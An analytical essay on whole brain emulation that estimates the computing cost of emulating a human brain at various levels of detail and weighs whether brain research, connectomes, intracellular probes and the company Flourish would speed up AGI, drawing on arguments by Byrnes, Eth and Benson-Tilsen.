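At the same price, running one human emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. A senior office worker costs around $200 an hour, so nobody would hire such an emulation for ordinary work.

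The emulation couldn't run much faster either. Every chip must finish a step before any can start the next. At normal speed, the chips have 100 microseconds per step, and with 20,000 chips the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds. The memo therefore puts the limit at around five times human speed. More chips would shorten the calculations, but at 100 times human speed each step would last only one microsecond, about the time a message takes to travel to another chip and back. The emulations Hanson describes, which run up to ten million times faster than people, would need very different hardware. On machines like today's, a project could use spare chips to run many more copies, but not to speed them up much.

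The price matters less if the brain model arrives late. Suppose the first human emulation works in 2048 and computing prices halve every two years until then. After 11 halvings, an hour of emulation would cost about $20 instead of $40,000, which is less than the worker costs.

Memory may not improve that quickly, though. Every two years for the past two decades, the processing speed of the best hardware has tripled, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. If the cost of an emulation falls by a factor of 1.6 every two years, an hour of emulation will cost about $230 in 2048, close to the worker's price. Sandberg's 2014 model tracks only the price of processing, so its hardware date may be too early for programs that depend on memory.

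### How much the answer depends on detail

In the main version of Sandberg's model, hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs. His runs centred on level 5 of the roadmap's scale, which needs about 700 times as much processing as the moderately complex model. If five compartments per neuron are enough, his result looks wrong, because computers that could run one human emulation already exist, but the scan and the brain model don't. The next table compares several levels of detail, assuming an H100-hour costs $2 now and that price halves 11 times by 2048. It covers processing speed but not memory.

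| Human brain model | Operations per second | H100s | Cost per hour now | Cost per hour in 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap level 4 (single spikes) | 10^18 | 15,000 | $30,000 | $15 |
| Five compartments, no savings | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | $420,000 | $200 |
| 500 compartments, synapses updated only on spikes | 3 × 10^19 | 450,000 | $900,000 | $440 |
| Roadmap level 5 (voltages in small compartments) | 10^22 | 150 million | $300 million | $150,000 |
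| Roadmap level 6 (adds small molecules) | 10^25 | 150 billion | $300 billion | $150 million |

The third and fourth rows both describe neurons divided into many small compartments, but their estimates differ by a factor of 300. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from how people count operations, even when they roughly agree about the biology. The updating trick also helps less with detailed neurons, because their voltages change constantly, leaving no quiet periods for the computer to skip.

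For the estimates in the first three rows, hardware is ready or nearly ready, and the date of the first human emulation depends on scanning and neuroscience. If the 10^22 figure is right, a project that can afford 200,000 H100s today will have to wait about 19 years, until 2045, for prices to fall 700-fold. That is close to Schons's optimistic date for the whole technology, so hardware could easily be the last requirement met, and at level 6 it almost certainly would be.

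The same figures affect the gap between the mouse and the human. If a human emulation needs 10^22 operations per second, a mouse emulation needs about 150,000 H100s. A large AI company could supply those now, so the wait for a human emulation would again be about 20 years. If each neuron is modeled with five compartments, computers can already handle both.

Experiments on flies and fish could narrow the range of estimates long before anyone has a model of a mammal's brain to run. Estimates near the top of the table will look more likely if a simulated fly with simple neurons passes every test that researchers can devise, and those in the lower rows will look more likely if it fails until they add ion channels and molecules.

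## Whether brain research speeds up AI, and whether scanning can advance without doing so

AI developers can read the same papers as emulation researchers, so a discovery that improves a brain model might also improve an AI. Bostrom expects this spillover to produce brain-like AI before a human emulation. Engineers have borrowed from neuroscience since the 1940s, and their record gives some idea of how much spillover to expect.

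### How the visual cortex shaped image recognition

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the clearest case of AI borrowing an idea from brain research. In 1959 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began publishing recordings from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small region, apparently because they pooled signals from many cells of the first type. In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modelled on these two types of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits.

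The network's layout came from the cortex, but its training method did not. LeCun's team used backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. The team also made the units in a layer share one small set of connection strengths, so a network that learned to detect an edge in one corner could detect it everywhere. A layer has 614,656 separate strengths to learn if each of its 784 units is connected to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image, but only 25 if the units share one 5-by-5 filter.

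The memo on emulation and AI cites a 2024 assessment by Samuel Gershman, a Harvard cognitive scientist, who argues that in the standard examples ideas have mostly gone from AI to neuroscience. In his view, even convolutional networks, the best counterexample, relied from the start on an unbiological shortcut, which was to share connection strengths. Neurons have no known way to do this.

Fukushima started from the cortex, but an engineer could have thought of the shared filter without experiments on cats, since a face looks the same wherever it appears in a photograph. Nobody knows how long that would have taken. The layout also matters less now. Since 2020, vision transformers, networks with very little of this layout built in, have matched convolutional networks when trained on enough data.

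### Dopamine and learning from reward

People often give reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, as a second example. Here the algorithm came first. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a general method for learning from the difference between one prediction and the next. In its usual form, the program calculates an error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the total reward the program expects from a given situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the program raises its prediction.

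In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1. When it arrives unexpectedly, δ is 1 and the neurons fire a burst. Once the monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, they fire the burst when the light comes on and not when the juice arrives, because δ is then 1 − 1 = 0. If the light comes on and no juice follows, δ is −1 and the neurons briefly stop firing.

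Sutton's method helped neuroscientists understand their recordings, and a later AI method did the same. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, an AI company, designed a program that learned the whole range of rewards it might get instead of the average. In 2020 a team from DeepMind and Harvard reported that dopamine neurons in mice also seem to represent a range of possible rewards, with some neurons predicting larger rewards than others.

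Sutton drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn to expect rewards. But the psychologists developed those theories by watching behaviour, without looking inside the brain, so the example is weak evidence about what AI developers could learn from a connectome or an emulated mouse.

### How much AI owes to neuroscience

An appendix to the memo sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much neuroscience influenced them. It rates the influence as strong for two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network. Five more have a weak connection, including Sutton's method and attention, the mechanism that lets a language model pick out relevant earlier words. The other 13 have no important connection to neuroscience. They include backpropagation, the transformer design behind today's language models, and training on human feedback. No innovation on the list after 2014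 has even a weak connection.

The list counts all 20 entries equally, although most of the later ones are improvements to the first. Some neuroscientists give their field more credit for that reason. In 2023 Anthony Zador and many colleagues called neuroscience a long-standing driver of AI and asked for more basic research combining the two fields. They wanted machines that could match animals at moving around and handling the physical world, where AI was weakest. Their view of the early history is compatible with the memo's list. But the order of arrival depends on how much the next discovery will contribute, and the last decade gives little reason to expect a lot.

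### How the memo arrives at one day

The memo's author uses this history to estimate how much sooner AGI would come if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. Suppose neuroscience contributes a fraction F of AI progress. Over T years it then brings AGI forward by F × T years. If the world spends N dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, an investment of S dollars pays for S / (N × T) of the total. Multiplying the two gives

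acceleration = F × T × S / (N × T) = F × S / N years

and T, the time until AGI, drops out. The table shows the memo's three cases.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience (S / N) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI comes sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo labels the last row as days "per year of AI timeline", which would make the central figure eight days if AGI were ten years away. That label must be a mistake, because T has already cancelled out.

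To estimate F, the author starts from the list of innovations, which suggests about 20% over the whole history of the field, 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The author also considers spending. Companies and governments spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and perhaps 2% as much on neuroscience that might help it. If neuroscience contributed much more than 2%, the author argues, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it. This second argument is weak because a company can read neuroscience papers without having paid for the experiments, so it has little reason to fund them even if they are valuable.

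The memo also gives three figures for N: $0.5 billion, $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion a year. The table uses the middle one. The lowest figure raises the central estimate to about two days, and the highest reduces it to between a quarter and half a day, so the choice hardly matters.

F matters more, and the 10% in the high case reflects the possibility that neuroscience may contribute nothing for years and then supply one idea that conventional AI was missing. The author assumes a 20% chance per decade of such a discovery, which would save five years, so the average saving is one year per decade, or 10%. But an average can hide a small chance of a large speedup. An average speedup of four days, for example, could come from a 1-in-500 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. People who think AGI would probably kill everyone might ignore a four-day shift in either direction and still object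 to the 1-in-500 chance.

### Whether the past is a good guide

Benson-Tilsen, who argues that emulation research is harmful on balance, accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI. He says his argument doesn't depend on that history. In his view, neuroscientists have so far found little that anyone could use because brains are hard to study, but a project that came close to emulating a person would have found a great deal.

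His reply affects large projects more than small ones. The memo treats $100 million of emulation research as equivalent to $100 million of average neuroscience, which is reasonable for early work on flies and worms. A project that reaches human emulation would cost tens of billions. Spending $30 billion would equal 20 years of relevant neuroscience at $1.5 billion a year, so the memo's formula gives an acceleration of about seven months if F is 3% and two years if F is 10%. If Benson-Tilsen is right that later discoveries are more useful to AI developers than early ones, even those figures are too low.

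However, a discovery can't speed up AGI if AGI already exists. Suppose the discoveries that would save those seven months come in 2045. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI won't have arrived by then, so the expected saving falls to less than two months. Conventional AI's lead therefore reduces the harm that brain research could do by speeding up AGI, but this wouldn't reassure Benson-Tilsen, who fears conventional AGI just as much.

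If he is right that few ideas have transferred because neuroscientists knew too little, more should transfer as they learn more. The complete fly connectomes, which are only about two years old, allow an early test.

### What AI has gained from the fly's wiring

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the wiring map of the male fly as the layout for an artificial network with 25.6 million connections. They kept only which neuron connects to which, and let training set the strength of every connection. One copy learned to add pairs of numbers with totals up to 100, and got 92.8% of new problems right, averaged over four training runs.

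To test whether the fly's wiring had helped, Cho and colleagues shuffled it while preserving each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The shuffled networks averaged 67.9%. In a second task, the network received sequences of signals through the fly's leg neurons, such as strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement of another. It had to match each sequence to the right English description, and succeeded 61.6% of the time with the real wiring and 44.2% with shuffled wiring, compared with about 17% for guessing. In a larger comparison, none of 20 shuffled networks did as well as the real one.

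This result is surprising because flies did not evolve to do addition. It suggests that the wiring contains structure that is useful for learning in general, but that structure may be quite simple. In the real network, about 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way between the same two neurons, and shuffling reduces this to about 0.5%. If these two-way connections explain the advantage, an engineer could add them to any network without scanning a brain. Repeating the shuffling while preserving them would show whether they do.

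Other tests have been less favourable. Cho and colleagues cite one comparison in which random layouts did about as well as biological ones, and a 2026 study of the fly's visual system in which most of the wiring's advantage disappeared once the networks started with the same connection strengths and the shuffled versions kept each neuron's number of connections. Copying a fly's design doesn't necessarily save computing either. The networks in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) use design principles from the fly's visual system but need more arithmetic than ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network.

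So far, this work is more research about flies than a contribution to AI. A network that gets one sum in 14 wrong won't replace existing AI systems. The evidence for Benson-Tilsen's view would be stronger if an AI company with no interest in flies adopted part of the design because it worked better.

### The company looking for the core algorithm

One group of investors is betting that a much larger transfer is possible. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, founded Flourish in 2025. In June 2026 the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), which relies on a report in Wired. Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. The $500 million is more than ten times the memo's estimate of annual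 world spending on brain emulation.

Flourish wants to find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm" and use it in AI. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with its own electron microscopes. Among other subjects, the laboratory will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that repeat across the cortex and may each process information in a similar way. Benson-Tilsen quotes a neuroscientist at the company who wants to collect data "across the nano, micro, and meso scales" to support the search. The company hopes for a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, and it is reportedly talking to a chipmaker about a processor to run it.

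Flourish's main promise is to save energy. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) gives a target of 20 to 50 watts, about what a laptop uses. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, and Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information. That would be about 600 watts, so meeting the target would cut power use by a factor of 12 to 30. The comparison is useful only if Flourish's model can do as much as the systems that now run on those cards, and Flourish hadn't shown a working system by June 2026. Tech Times also points out that a single core algorithm may not exist.

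If the memo's formula applied to Flourish, $500 million would bring AGI forward by about four days. Flourish's investors presumably expect more, but the size of the funding round doesn't show that the idea works. They could make money from a low-power chip without bringing AGI any closer, and people who fund start-ups know that most of them fail.

It does show that at least one well-funded company would use better tools for studying brains if emulation researchers developed them. Benson-Tilsen considers this an argument against developing them, unless Flourish or somebody else has already found the dangerous algorithms but hasn't yet turned them into a powerful AI. In that case, an emulation project could reveal little more that is dangerous, and he thinks it might be worth trying to finish an emulation first.

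### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to work like the brain, thinks people can choose which parts of brain research to speed up. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he distinguishes large regions that run general learning algorithms, such as the cortex and cerebellum, from the much smaller hypothalamus and brainstem, which contain hundreds of specialised circuits. Among other things, these circuits determine what a person finds rewarding, including the company and approval of other people.

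Byrnes wants scientists to understand the second kind first. If they work out the cortex's learning algorithm before they understand the hypothalamus, AI developers will be able to build a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about anybody. He thinks this order is likely at present, because nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and the regions it works with. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it's more uniform.

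He expects connectomes to help with the hypothalamus much more than with the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and it shows very little about how the learning works, just as a finished language model's weights show very little about how developers trained it. The circuits of the hypothalamus are largely innate, so a map shows the design itself. Researchers have mapped few of these circuits by hand, except where a disease made it worthwhile. They know a lot about the circuits for hunger, for example, because of obesity.

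The comparison with a language model is less reassuring than it seems, because somebody who obtained the file could still see how many layers the model had and how they connected. A map of the cortex would similarly show which types of cell connect to which, and Cho and colleagues got their results from this kind of information after discarding the connection strengths. Byrnes would answer that more maps would add little, because neuroscientists already have a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and, by his guess, hundreds of thousands of papers on how the cortex is organised.

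This answer becomes weaker as scanning gets cheaper. With one map, a researcher sees only the result of learning. With maps of 20 mice that have learned a maze and 20 that haven't, a researcher could look for the changes that learning makes and start to work out the rule behind them. Emulation also needs scans that show receptors and other molecules as well as wiring. Those molecules help change synapses, so the best scans for emulation are also the best for finding the learning algorithm. Flourish's decision to buy electron microscopes suggests that it expects to learn about the algorithm from maps of the cortex.

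### Scanning some regions and not others

A more careful version of Byrnes's proposal would specify regions as well as methods. The human hypothalamus has a volume of about four cubic centimetres, which is 0.3% of the human brain but eight times the volume of a mouse's whole brain. If a mouse connectome costs $100 million, as Schons hopes, mapping the human hypothalamus at the same price per cubic millimetre would cost about $800 million, a small fraction of the price of scanning a whole human brain. It would also avoid a problem with using animal brains, since Byrnes suspects that human social instincts differ even from those of chimpanzees.

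Scanning can advance without any search for the brain's algorithm, but nobody could stop others from using the same microscopes on the cortex. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (October 2026) described a project led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome. He wants to make this kind of imaging available across biology, not to find the algorithm. If the project succeeds, a company that does want the algorithm will have better equipment to choose from.

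Mapping only the hypothalamus would also lose a benefit that Byrnes hopes to get from complete human connectomes. He agrees with Bostrom that people will probably understand the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI before they can emulate anyone. But if complete connectomes were already in storage, the understanding that made brain-like AGI possible would make emulation possible at almost the same time. With good secrecy and some luck, a project might have emulations for a few years before anybody else had brain-like AGI.

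He gives several reasons why even that might fail. Developers could fill gaps in their understanding with artificial parts, but an emulation that did this would lose the person. The scans might lack something that memories depend on. Or the most natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might differ so much from how neurons run them that nobody could translate a person's memories without damaging them.

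Timing is a bigger problem, because Byrnes's plan needs human scans to be ready before anybody understands the cortex. In 2023 he thought it was "not crazy" to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer who worked on the fly connectome at Princeton replied that even a mouse connectome in about ten years was somewhat optimistic, and that he firmly expected AGI to arrive by other means well before emulation. Three years later there is no complete map of a mouse brain, and each year's delay in scanning makes the plan less likely to work.

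Benson-Tilsen says he believes Byrnes "a little bit". He is doubtful because he thinks connectomics will either fail to lead to human emulation, and so lose much of its value, or succeed and produce powerful partial emulations on the way. This seems right about emulation, but mapping the hypothalamus could be worthwhile even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

### Eth's case for tiny probes

In 2017 Daniel Eth proposed a different tool, probes small enough to record inside brain cells. Much of the brain's information processing takes place there, on a scale of nanometres, so he thinks nobody is likely to emulate a brain without such probes. Neuromorphic AI, emulation's most dangerous competitor, follows the brain's principles only loosely and can do without much of this detail. Better probes should therefore help emulation more.

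The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If probes bring emulation forward by a years and neuromorphic AGI by b years, emulation gains a − b years on neuromorphic AGI. Eth gives a good reason to think that a is large, but that may not be enough to put emulation first. Suppose that without probes neuromorphic AGI would arrive in 2050 and emulation in 2080, and that probes bring emulation forward by 25 years and neuromorphic AGI by five. Neuromorphic AGI then arrives in 2045 and emulation in 2055. Emulation has gained 20 years but still comes second, and the outcome that Eth wanted to avoid comes five years sooner. With neuromorphic AGI five years sooner, probes would have to bring emulation forward by more than 35 years to reverse the order.

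It is also uncertain whether b is small. A probe inside a living neuron could record how its synapses change while the animal learns, which connectomes don't show. By Byrnes's reasoning, probes are therefore among the riskiest tools to develop. He and Eth would both like emulation to come before brain-like AGI, but Eth wants to speed up the development of probes, which are the tool most likely to reveal the cortex's learning rule.

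Emulation may not need the probes. If modellers can infer how neurons behave from scans, as Schons and his colleagues hope, probes would mainly benefit people who study learning. If they can't, the most likely reason is plasticity, because scans of dead tissue can't show synapses changing. Both the emulation project and Flourish would then need probes to find the learning rule.

Research on plasticity is the hardest to separate from research that speeds up AI. Every emulation that can form new memories needs an accurate rule for how cortical synapses change, and such a rule might give AI developers what they most want. Faster microscopes, better tracing and maps of the hypothalamus are of fairly little use to them.

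### Evidence that could change the argument

Byrnes thinks that connectomes reveal little about learning, and Flourish's work could test this. He is wrong if the company maps cortical columns and derives from them a learning rule that beats standard methods with the same data and computing power. If it maps the columns but gets its useful ideas from recordings of living neurons, he is right about maps, and Eth should worry about probes. Byrnes's hopes for the hypothalamus need a separate test, such as whether a map lets researchers predict which neurons make a mouse look after its pups and what happens when those neurons are silenced.

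The best available test of Eth's argument is to try to predict the activity of the 75,000 recorded mouse neurons from the scan alone. If modellers keep failing until they add measurements from inside living neurons, emulation needs something like his probes. Accurate predictions without such measurements would remove the main reason to think probes favour emulation, at least for behaviour that doesn't involve learning.

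The disagreement between the memo's author and Benson-Tilsen will take longer to resolve, because it concerns knowledge that nobody has yet. Suppose laboratories have a fly emulation within ten years that learns as real flies do. If several AI companies then adopt mechanisms from it, and their systems get worse when engineers remove those mechanisms, the memo's 3% will look too low. If the companies ignore it, Benson-Tilsen can no longer say that little has transferred to AI because little was known about the brain. He could still reply that a fly has few abilities an AI company needs, and that a mouse emulation will be different.
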